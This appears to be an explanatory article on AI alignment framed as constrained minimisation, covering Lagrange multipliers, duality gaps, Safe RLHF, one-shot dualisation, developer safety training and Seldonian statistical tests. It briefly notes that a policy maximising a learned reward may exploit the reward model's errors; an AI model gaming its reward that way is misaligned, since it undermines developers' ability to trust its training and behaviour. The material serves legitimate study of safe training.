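# Alignment as constrained minimisation, and whether training can be guaranteed to reach a safe optimum

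## Constrained minimisation and how language-model training is written as one

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. One formal account, drawn from mathematical optimisation, defines an aligned model as one that does its task as well as possible while meeting explicit safety requirements. Finding such a model is a problem of constrained minimisation, which means finding the lowest value of some quantity among the options that satisfy stated conditions. Mathematicians can prove that a procedure reaches the solution for many problems of this form, and people who favour this account hope for similar proofs about the training of language models. Others doubt that such proofs exist, or that they would establish safety if they did.

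### The general problem

Let θ stand for whatever one is choosing: a single number, a production plan, the billions of weights in a neural network. A function f(θ), the objective, measures how bad the choice is, and functions g₁(θ), g₂(θ) and so on measure by how much it breaks each requirement. The problem is to

minimise f(θ) subject to g_i(θ) ≤ 0 for every i.

A choice that meets every requirement is *feasible*, and all the feasible choices together form the feasible set. A choice that meets each requirement with room to spare is *strictly feasible*. For example, suppose we minimise (θ − 3)² subject to θ ≤ 1. Without the requirement, the objective would be lowest at θ = 3, which is not feasible. The feasible set is every number up to and including 1, and within it the objective is lowest at θ = 1, where it equals 4.

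The standard way to handle requirements is to put a price on breaking them. The *Lagrangian* adds each g_i to the objective, weighted by a number λ_i ≥ 0, the *Lagrange multiplier*:

L(θ, λ) = f(θ) + λ₁g₁(θ) + λ₂g₂(θ) + …

One then minimises L without constraints and looks for the multiplier λ at which the minimum solves the original constrained problem. Suppose the objective is (θ − 3)² and the requirement is θ ≤ 1, so that L = (θ − 3)² + λ(θ − 1). With λ = 2, the minimum is at θ = 2, which is still over the limit. With λ = 6, it is at θ = 0, which is stricter than necessary. With λ = 4, it is at exactly θ = 1. The right λ also measures how strongly the limit affects the best attainable objective. Loosening the limit from 1 to 1.01 lowers that objective by about 0.04, four times the change in the limit. If the limit were 5, the unconstrained minimum at θ = 3 would already satisfy it, and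 the right λ would be zero. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* gives the general rule, called complementary slackness: a requirement's multiplier can be positive only if the solution lies exactly at the limit.

For any nonnegative multipliers λ, let d(λ) be the lowest value of L over all θ, feasible or not. This value never exceeds the true optimum, because every g_i is zero or negative at a feasible θ, so the terms λ_i g_i cannot raise the total, and minimising over a larger set cannot raise it either. This result is called *weak duality*, and it holds for every problem. The *dual problem* is to find the multipliers that maximise d(λ), and the *duality gap* is the difference between that maximum and the true optimum. In the small case, d(λ) = 2λ − λ²/4, which peaks at 4 when λ = 4. This equals the true optimum, so the duality gap is zero.

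Whether the gap is zero depends mostly on convexity. A function is *convex* if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so a bowl is convex but a mountain range is not. A problem is convex if its objective and requirements are convex and the set of options has no dents or holes. For convex problems, *Slater's condition*, that at least one choice is strictly feasible, is enough to make the gap zero. In the small case, θ = 0 is such a choice.

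Convexity also affects which kind of optimum a training method can be guaranteed to find. A *global optimum* is a feasible choice that no other feasible choice beats. A *local optimum* is a feasible choice that no nearby feasible choice beats. At a *stationary point*, the slope of the objective plus the constraints, each weighted by a non-negative multiplier, is zero. Such a point may be a local minimum, a saddle point or a local maximum. Training methods for neural networks follow slopes, so without further assumptions a stationary point is about the most that theory can promise. In a convex problem, a feasible stationary point whose multipliers satisfy complementary slackness is a global optimum, but neural-network problems are not convex.

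Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a simple non-convex problem that cannot be solved by minimising the Lagrangian at any fixed multiplier λ. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.6. The solution is x ≈ 0.64, where the objective is 0.8. For any λ below 1, the Lagrangian is lowest at x = π/2, which violates the constraint. For any λ above 1, it is lowest at x = 0, which satisfies the constraint but gives an objective of 1. At λ = 0.75 the solution is a stationary point of the Lagrangian, but it is a maximum. The dual problem has a maximum of 0.4, which leaves a gap of 0.4 even though x = 0 is strictly feasible, because Slater's condition guarantees a zero gap only when the problem is convex.

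### A language model as a policy

Mathematically, a language model is a rule that gives each prompt x a probability distribution over responses y. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts, such a rule is called a *policy*, and π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) starts from this definition, as does most of the theory.

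The training method here is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a *reward model* r(x, y), which learns to score how good a response is. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score well. Developers usually relate preferences to scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores matters. Under this model, people are equally likely to prefer either of two responses with equal scores, and they prefer a response that scores one point higher 73 per cent of the time. Lambert lists preference training alongside instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so a theorem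 about RLHF now covers only one of several stages in this phase of training.

Reward models are approximations, so a policy that maximises only the learned score in the last step of RLHF may exploit their errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for penalising movement away from the *reference policy* π_ref, the model as it stood before this step. The penalty is proportional to the *KL divergence*, the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the new model's responses, which is zero if nothing has changed. If the new model gives only responses that together had a probability of one in a thousand under the reference policy, the divergence is at least 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Training software often estimates the divergence token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

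The coefficient β, which sets the strength of the penalty, is a Lagrange multiplier. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) note in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that penalising the KL divergence by β per nat is equivalent to capping it at some value. The problem over policies is convex, and the reference policy is strictly feasible because its divergence is zero, so there is no duality gap.

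None of this mentions harm. A single reward model has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness into one score, and the two can conflict. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a thorough answer to a question about how to become a serial killer, which is helpful in the narrow sense but harmful. They had crowdworkers rank responses on each quality separately, then fitted a *cost model* c(x, y) to the harm rankings and to labels of safe or unsafe. The cost model is designed to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below zero.

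### The standard problem

These pieces combine into the problem that Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, take as their starting point:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ.

Here E is an average over prompts from some distribution and over the policy's responses to them, and τ is the highest average cost that the developers will accept. Maximising a quantity is the same as minimising its negative, so this is the general problem with f(π) = −E[r] + β·KL and g(π) = E[c] − τ. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, presents the RLHF objective directly as minimising negative reward while staying close to a reference model. Li and colleagues allow several requirements, each with its own multiplier.

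In this setting the multiplier combines the two scores into one, r − λc. At λ = 0 the problem is ordinary RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the average cost of the best policy never rises as λ increases. If the requirement rules out the policy that ordinary RLHF would choose, complementary slackness implies that the optimal policy has an average cost of exactly τ, so it is only as safe as the developers required.

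The problem is convex in *distribution space*, the set of all conceivable policies. If a model follows policy A for half of its responses and policy B for the other half, its expected reward and expected cost are the averages of the two policies' values, and the KL term is convex. Slater's condition then requires only that some policy have an average cost strictly below τ, and a policy that refuses every request would often meet this condition. But developers adjust the weights of a particular network, so they work in *parameter space*, the set of policies that those weights can express. Averaging two sets of weights does not average the behaviour, and Li and colleagues note that the problem is well-behaved over all policies but not once the variable is θ. A proof for distribution space therefore does not carry over to the network without further argument.

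This approach derives from the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) use it as the common frame for safe reinforcement learning in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A Markov decision process describes a controller that moves from state to state by taking actions and collects a reward at each step. The constrained version adds costs and, in its most common form, limits their expected total. Altman was concerned with engineering problems; Routledge, the publisher, mentions minimising delays and losses and maximising throughput, and the book treats the control of a queue at length. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, applied the same formulation to models that read images as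 well as text and found training highly unstable.

### Why a threshold rather than a fixed weight

A developer could skip the threshold, pick λ by hand and train on the weighted sum. OpenAI explained why it preferred constraints when it released *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks for safety research. Its example was a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the developers instead choose an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate. Similarly, when a chatbot is trained with a fixed weight, enough extra helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm, whereas under a threshold it cannot make up for harm beyond the stated level.

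In a convex problem, some fixed penalty coefficient gives the same solution as constrained minimisation. Ramirez and colleagues accept this, but argue that deep learning is rarely convex and that nobody knows the right coefficient beforehand. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. None of the 20 fixed coefficients they tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit that target. When they let the multiplier adjust during training instead, 15 of 20 settings for its step size did. At the target, the classifier was 84 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed coefficient that came closest. They grant that a finer search might well have found a good coefficient, but it would have taken more training runs.

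Their other argument holds even where the geometry poses no problem. Anyone can check whether a model meets a threshold and see when that threshold has been relaxed. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. A model that should produce no unsafe responses may then produce a few in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness, without anyone having recorded that trade-off. This seems the strongest reason to prefer constraints, but it applies only to real requirements. For a soft preference, such as one for short answers, Ramirez and colleagues think a penalty may be better. They also concede that constrained training can oscillate or even diverge.

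### Three strengths of requirement

The requirement that the cost stay below the threshold can mean several things. The standard problem uses the weakest version, which limits only the average cost, E[c] ≤ τ. A stricter version, called a chance constraint, limits the probability of a harmful response to at most some small δ. The strictest requires c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response.

A limit on average cost does not distinguish common, mild harms from rare, severe ones. With a threshold of 0.01, a model passes if one response in a hundred has a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0. It also passes if one in ten thousand has a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of 0. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) objects to expected-cost limits because the mean is a single statistic, while rare, severe harms such as leaks of private data sit in the tail of the distribution.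 *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a toy problem that shows how limiting the average differs from limiting every run. Each step to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and a step to the right ends the run. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then ends the run. If only the average damage must stay within 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step, so about one run in six does no damage and about one in six does ten units or more.

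If a harmful response is assigned a cost of 1 and any other response a cost of 0, the average cost is the rate of harmful responses, so limiting the average also limits the probability of harm. For a sequence of actions, a suitable cost makes the average limit imply the probabilistic one, according to *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but the reverse does not hold.

Dai and colleagues began with the strictest version, which requires every response to every prompt to be harmless. They then required harmlessness only on average, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that all possible responses are safe. A more basic obstacle is that language models compute token probabilities with the softmax, a function whose output is never exactly zero. Unless a filter removes some tokens, every possible response has a nonzero probability,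 including harmful ones, so no such model can fully meet the strictest requirement.

### What "training converges to a safe optimum" asserts

A *safe optimum* is a solution of the training problem that satisfies the formal constraints and also behaves safely in practice. The claim that training converges to a safe optimum combines three claims, each of which can be false even if the others are true.

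One assumption is that the algorithm reaches an optimum of the problem as written. Standard methods alternate between improving the model and adjusting the multiplier on the constraint. Li and colleagues point out that, even in distribution space, the usual guarantee covers only the average of the models produced during training, while developers deploy the last one. There is also direct evidence of a shortfall in the simpler problem whose only constraint is a KL budget. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived the highest reward attainable for each budget and compared it with what training achieves on a safety task and a summarisation task. Three common training algorithms, PPO, GRPO and DPO, ended well below that maximum. Drawing several responses from the model before this training and keeping the best-scoring one came close to it.

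Another assumption is that the written constraint captures harm. The optimiser uses the cost model's scores, so a harmful response that scores as harmless counts as safe. Monteiro Paes and colleagues analysed the parallel problem for reward by comparing policies trained on perfect and flawed reward models. The gap between the two policies grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β, so a weak KL penalty (a small β) makes a flawed reward model much more dangerous. Better optimisation does not help with this problem and may make it worse.

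The third is that compliance extends beyond the training data. The average in E[c] ≤ τ is over a particular distribution of prompts, and users may send prompts unlike those in it. Chittepu and colleagues, who steer a frozen model, set λ using a small sample of prompts and caution that the result may be sensitive to differences between that sample and the prompts in deployment. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for constraints in general, but add that fixed penalties need not generalise any better.

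## The view that the constrained problem can be solved with proof

Researchers who study constrained learning are the most hopeful about guarantees. They argue that the standard problem is easier than it looks because it has no duality gap over all policies, its solution has an explicit formula, and developers can calculate the right multiplier λ before training. These results come largely from a group around Dongsheng Ding, Alejandro Ribeiro and Osbert Bastani, much of whose work comes from the University of Pennsylvania. Dai and colleagues at Peking University contributed a practical training method, *Safe RLHF*. The theorems mostly take the reward model, the cost model and the prompts as given, so they are about solving the problem as written.

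### Why there is no duality gap over policies

The basic theorem is older than the work on language models. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent that must maximise one total reward while keeping several others above set minimums, with later steps counting for less. This problem is not convex in the policy, because an early action changes the situations the agent meets later. Suppose a corridor forks twice, with exits at left–left and right–right. An agent that always turns left gets out, and so does one that always turns right. An agent that tosses a coin at each fork gets out only half the time, so averaging the two policies' choices does not average their results.

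The proof instead describes a policy by the (discounted) share of time that the agent spends in each situation taking each action. Every total is a weighted sum of these shares. Any average of two achievable sets of shares is also achievable, although the policy that produces it may look unlike either original. In the corridor, the policy that produces the even average tosses a coin at the first fork and then turns the same way again. So for any two policies, there is a third whose totals all lie halfway between theirs, or any other chosen fraction of the way from one to the other.

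The best attainable reward is therefore a concave function of the floors. As the floors rise by equal steps, the reward falls by steps that never get smaller. A classical theorem then implies that the duality gap is zero, provided that the rewards are bounded and some policy strictly exceeds every floor. Paternain and colleagues needed no other assumptions.

The same mechanism closes the gap in the problem of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.6, where the true optimum is 0.8 and the dual reaches only 0.4. Suppose x is 0 with probability 0.4 and π/2 with probability 0.6, and the limit applies to the average of sin x. That average is then 0.6, and the average of cos x is 0.4, which matches the dual. Mixing removes the gap only because the limit applies to an average, since 60% of picks have sin x = 1, far over the limit.

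A zero gap does not by itself produce a solution, as Paternain and colleagues acknowledge. Evaluating the dual function at a single λ requires finding the best policy for that λ, which is a full reinforcement-learning problem. Their convergence proof assumes an algorithm that always finds a policy within a fixed error of the best one. They tested the method on a small grid where an agent had to cross one of two bridges. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99 per cent probability. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. When the agent instead took one ordinary learning step per update of λ, the gap shrank more slowly, and the theory guarantees only that it ends up near zero. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases.

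### Safe RLHF, the first application to language models

Dai and colleagues applied this approach to language models in 2023, in what they believed was the first combination of safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. Their experiments are now dated. They used Alpaca-7B, which was already behind the state of the art, and covered only single-turn conversations. But later work on this approach starts from their formulation, and much of it reuses their data, scorers or the same base model.

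They first had crowdworkers check each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse, and mark the answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The task was clearer when workers ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

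The safe and unsafe labels also fix the zero of the cost model. Rankings determine only the differences between scores, so without the labels a threshold on the cost model's output would mean little.

Having replaced the requirement on every response with one on the average, they trained on E[c] + d ≤ 0, where d is a margin that they could raise to make harmful responses rarer. Training alternates between two updates:

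1. The model answers a batch of prompts, the two scorers grade the answers, and a reinforcement-learning step moves the weights towards a higher value of r − λc, with a KL penalty.
2. The multiplier then changes by the rule ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(average cost + d), where α is a step size and the average cost is a moving average over recent batches.

λ rises when the model exceeds the limit, so the next step penalises harm more heavily, and falls when the model is comfortably within it, so helpfulness counts for more. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive. This procedure came without a proof. In 2026, Li and colleagues still described it as an open question how to design such alternating updates so that the final model provably converges, and then offered their own method.

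Dai and colleagues ran the whole pipeline three times. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08 per cent for Alpaca-7B to 2.45 per cent for the final model. Human judges also rated the final model much more helpful, by 364 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, so it had not become safer by refusing everything. It is harder to tell how much of this the constraint achieved, because each round also used new preference data and new scorers. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that it handled badly and added them to the training set. The limit on average cost also changed, from 0 in the first round to −3 in the other two.

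In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues tested the adjustable multiplier more directly by training models on r − νc with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. They had GPT-4 compare each model with Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

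This result does not fit easily with the theory, which implies that the right fixed weight should give the same model as adjusting λ during training. Perhaps the right weight lay between two of the seven, or perhaps neither kind of run got close to its optimum. The comparison may also have been uneven, because Safe RLHF divides its combined score by 1 + λ but not the KL penalty, so the penalty's relative weight grows as λ rises. The finding cannot show that fixed weights are worse in principle, and the next development in this line of work depends on their being just as good.

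### The formula for the best policy

With the KL penalty in the objective, the best policy for a given λ can be written down exactly. Let h(x, y) be a response's safety score minus its threshold. If the safety score is the negative of the cost and the cost limit is τ, then h = τ − c, and the requirement becomes E[h] ≥ 0. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = E[r + λh] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Now take the reference policy and multiply the probability of each response by an exponential factor that depends on its combined score:

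π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) + λh(x, y))/β) / Z_λ(x).

The number Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It equals the average of exp((r + λh)/β) over the reference policy's responses to the prompt x. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

r + λh = β·log(π_λ/π_ref) + β·log Z_λ(x).

Put this into the Lagrangian and the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

L(π, λ) = β·E[log Z_λ(x)] − β·KL(π‖π_λ).

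Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes only when π = π_λ, so π_λ is the best policy for this λ, and the only one. The dual function is what remains when that term is zero:

D(λ) = β·E[log Z_λ(x)].

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, derived the dual function in this form. Because the original problem is a maximisation, the dual problem is to minimise D over λ ≥ 0. The slope of D at λ is the average of h under π_λ, and its curvature is the variance of h (averaged over prompts) divided by β. A variance is never negative, so D is convex. Where the slope is negative, π_λ breaks the requirement and λ is too low. As Chittepu and colleagues put it in their own version of the result, a search over all possible policies has become a search for one number. If there are several requirements, the search is for one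 number per requirement.

The value of β has a large effect in this formula. If one response scores one point higher than another, that difference multiplies their probability ratio by about 2.7 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the KL coefficient Dai and colleagues used, the factor would be about 22,000.

### A worked example with two responses

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses: a harmful answer with reward 2 and cost 1, and a refusal with reward 0 and cost −1. The reference policy gives each half the time, and β = 1. If p is the probability of the harmful answer, the average reward is 2p and the average cost is 2p − 1.

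According to the formula, the odds of the harmful answer against the refusal are exp(2 − λ) to exp(λ), or e^(2−2λ) to 1. The threshold cancels out because it shifts both scores equally. Without a constraint, λ = 0 and the odds are about 7.4 to 1, so the model gives the harmful answer 88 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens as the limit on average cost tightens.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Harmful answers | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
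|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 88% | 1.76 | 1.43 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.8 | 2.10 | 10% | 0.20 | −0.17 |
| −0.98 | 3.30 | 1% | 0.02 | −0.62 |
| −1 | no finite value | 0% | 0 | −0.69 |

With the limit set at 0, where the cost model puts the boundary between safe and unsafe, half of the responses are still harmful because each refusal offsets one harmful answer. The dual function for this limit is D(λ) = log[(e^(2−λ) + e^λ)/2]. Its minimum is 1, at λ = 1, which equals the value of the constrained problem, so the duality gap is zero, as the theory guarantees. To reduce harmful answers to 10 per cent, the developers would have to lower the limit on average cost to −0.8, for which λ ≈ 2.10.

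A limit of −1 means that the model must never give the harmful answer. Only the policy that always refuses meets this limit, and it meets it exactly, so Slater's condition fails. The odds of the harmful answer, e^(2−2λ), are positive for every finite λ, so no finite multiplier produces this policy. The dual function falls towards the true optimum of −0.69 as λ grows but never reaches it, and an algorithm that raised λ after every violation would never stop. Defenders of the approach can fairly reply that very low rates are achievable. In this example, a λ of only about 7.9 reduces the rate of harmful answers to one in a million.

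The KL penalty is essential for recovering the best policy from the multiplier. Without it (β = 0), the best policy under a cost limit of 0 is still an even mixture of the two responses, and the duality gap is still zero. But the policy that optimises the Lagrangian always gives the harmful answer when λ is below 1 and always refuses when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 all policies tie, so knowing the right multiplier is not enough to identify which policy to use. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this difficulty for agents in general. In some problems, no fixed weighting of the rewards leads to the desired policy, even though the duality gap is zero. In the language-model problem, the KL penalty breaks the tie because it leaves one best policy for each λ.

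### Finding the multiplier before training

Z_λ(x) is an average over the responses of the reference policy, which already exists. Huang and colleagues saw that developers could therefore find λ without training a model. Developers sample responses from the reference model, score each one for reward and safety, and store the scores. They then use these scores to minimise D(λ), a small convex problem that standard methods solve quickly. They can reuse the scores if they later want a different β or a stricter limit. After finding λ, they train the language model once, with r + λh as an ordinary reward, which is why Huang and colleagues call the method one-shot alignment. Safe RLHF, by contrast, has to keep adjusting λ while the model is changing.

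Their slightly different requirement is that the trained model's average safety score must exceed the reference model's by a chosen margin. This comparison makes sense even if the safety scorer has an arbitrary zero point for each prompt.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. For each of eight margins, they calculated λ, predicted how much safer the model would become, and then trained it. They used the combined score to pick the better of two responses and trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without reinforcement learning. The measured gains in safety matched the predictions well, and the models nearly met their constraints. In evaluations by GPT-4 Turbo, these models were safer at any given level of helpfulness than those trained with the other methods compared, including Safe RLHF.

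The match between prediction and measurement is the best evidence in this section for the constrained-learning view. The formula holds for all conceivable policies, and the experiment suggests that a real network can come close to the formula's predictions. However, the match is not evidence about harm itself, because the same cost model, released by Dai and colleagues, supplied both the predictions and the measurements.

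The estimate of λ settled after about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict margins. A likely reason is that strict margins depend on safe responses that the reference model seldom gives, so a small sample contains too few of them.

Huang and colleagues also prove a theorem about imperfect scorers. If the safety scorer has an average error of ε, the trained model misses its margin by an amount proportional to ε, and errors in the reward scorer reduce the objective in the same way. But ε is measured on responses from the reference model, and training moves the model towards other responses. When β is small, this shift can be very large, and the constant of proportionality may be large too. Monteiro Paes and colleagues similarly find that the damage from a flawed reward model can grow exponentially with 1/β.

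*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) splits the formula's exponential into two factors, exp(r/β) and exp(λh/β). A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first and then train the resulting model for safety, or the reverse, and in theory reach the same optimum as by training for both at once. In the two-response example with λ = 1, the helpfulness stage raises the share of harmful answers from 50 to 88 per cent, and the safety stage brings it back to 50. Each stage can use its own data and training algorithm. Wachi and colleagues report that their version of Alpaca-7B was more helpful and more harmless than Safe RLHF's. But the two stages give the constrained optimum only if λ is right, and Huang and colleagues object that the stepwise method sets it conservatively.

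Their paper also gives an upper bound on λ, which can be computed from any policy that is safer than required, such as one that refuses whenever a request might be unsafe. The right λ is at most the value lost by switching from the best policy to this cautious one, divided by the cautious policy's safety margin. In the example with a cost limit of 0, always refusing has a margin of 1 and loses 1.69, so λ cannot exceed 1.69; its actual value is 1. As the cost limit approaches −1, the margin shrinks to zero and the bound becomes useless, for the same reason that Slater's condition fails at −1.

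These formulas all describe the best conceivable policy. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that the λ that is right when any policy is allowed may not be right for a particular network, whose problem is not convex. Their method therefore starts from a one-shot solution, then repeatedly measures how far the trained model is from meeting its constraints, adjusts λ and trains again. They prove that the result is close to the ideal policy, with an error that depends on how well the network can imitate an arbitrary policy.

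### What leading developers say about their own training

Leading developers also describe safety in terms of constraints, but their published methods are different. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's account of how it trained GPT-5, comes closest. The training it describes was meant to replace an older approach in which the model decided from the request alone whether to comply or refuse. That approach was brittle. OpenAI's o3 model refused to give details of an electrical firing circuit for fireworks material when the wording was suspicious, but answered in full when the same question read like an engineering problem. The new training is based on evaluating the response instead. Its stated aim is to make the model as helpful as possible while keeping to the safety policy, which is the standard constrained problem stated in words.

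The reward for each response, however, is the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A clear violation scores zero for safety, so it earns no reward however helpful it is. For borderline responses, the two scores trade off by a fixed rule. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 earns the same reward as a fully safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.5. The method sets no limit on the average rate of violations and has no multiplier that rises when there are too many.

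The new method still seems to have worked well. Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with the older method and one with the new. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged 90 per cent of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87 per cent of the other's. They found the new model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent. It also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe responses. The released models, GPT-5 and o3, differed more in how severe their failures were. Among unsafe responses to prompts about biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's, though the two models differ in much besides their safety training. Yuan and colleagues mention Safe RLHF as an alternative but did not compare their method with it, so the results do not show which is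 better.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which describes the model and its safety testing, states that the aim is to "maximize helpfulness subject to the safety policy's constraints" and refers readers to the same paper. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model released in February 2025, describes something similar, a preference for responses that both comply with policy and are more helpful.

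Anthropic uses the word "constraint" in its ordinary sense. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long document setting out the values and priorities it wants them to have. Most of the document asks for judgement, but it also lists a few hard constraints that Claude should never violate. One example in Anthropic's summary is a ban on giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. The company uses the constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). Such training can make violations rarer, but it does not solve a constrained problem. The Lagrangian method could not enforce an absolute prohibition exactly either, because such a prohibition corresponds to the limit of −1 in the two-response example, for which no finite multiplier exists.

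None of these documents reports a solver that adjusts a multiplier until the model meets a stated limit. Developers do not publish their full training recipes, so one may use such a solver without saying so. The published tests by Dai, Huang and Wachi and their colleagues all used Alpaca-7B.

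## The view that the guarantee should come from testing the trained model

The theorems about solving the constrained problem describe all conceivable policies, whereas developers train particular networks with largely private recipes. Other researchers argue that this mismatch need not matter, because nobody has to prove anything about training if the finished model passes a statistical test with a known error rate. Such a test requires no assumptions about convexity, multipliers or the method that produced the model.

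### The Seldonian framework

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, gave this idea a general form. They call their algorithms Seldonian after Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user supplies a function g, which is above zero when a model behaves undesirably, and a tolerance δ. If a(D) is the model that algorithm a produces from data D, the designer of the algorithm must ensure that

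Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Only the data is random here. A given model either meets the requirement or does not, so the probability describes the procedure rather than any one model. If many people ran the procedure on fresh datasets with δ = 0.05, at most about one in twenty would get a model that fails the requirement.

It would be a mistake to apply the same tolerance to each model separately and then search for one that passes. Suppose a developer checks 100 models, all of them unsafe, with a test that wrongly passes an unsafe model 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one model passes is 99.4 per cent. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by testing a single model on data that played no part in choosing it:

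1. The algorithm splits the data in two.
2. It uses one part to choose a candidate that performs well and looks likely to pass the test.
3. It uses the other part to calculate an upper bound on g that holds with probability 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The bound can come from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded quantity, or from Student's t-test, which assumes that the sample average is normally distributed. Suppose at most 5 per cent of responses may be harmful, and a developer tests 1,000 responses at 95 per cent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality adds 3.9 percentage points to the observed rate, so the model passes with at most 11 harmful responses, whereas with the t-test it passes with up to 39. Because the t-test's assumption holds only approximately, Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that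 rely on it "quasi-Seldonian".

The algorithm must be able to return no model. UMass' *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the framework, explains that a user may ask for the impossible, such as several conflicting kinds of fairness at once, or may want high confidence from very little data. But an algorithm that never returned a model would trivially satisfy the guarantee. Because the algorithm may return nothing, the framework is most useful where there is an existing system to fall back on.

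In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a difference in average error of about 0.3 grade points. Two quasi-Seldonian algorithms kept the difference within 0.05, the limit the researchers had set. In another experiment, an algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. It found improvements with one to five months of data, and in 200 trials it never chose a policy that made low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar.

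### High-confidence RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the framework to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, keeps the separate reward and cost models of Safe RLHF and defines g as the average cost minus the limit τ. A candidate whose true average cost was exactly τ would pass a test with δ = 0.1 only 10 per cent of the time. They therefore train against a pessimistic version of the constraint:

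average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ.

K depends on δ, and it shrinks as the training batches and the test set grow. With batches of 128 responses, a test set of 4,000 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives K ≈ 0.5. The final test adds only about 0.02 standard deviations, so the training target is well below the limit. Training still adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, as in Safe RLHF, but the guarantee does not depend on whether that process converges.

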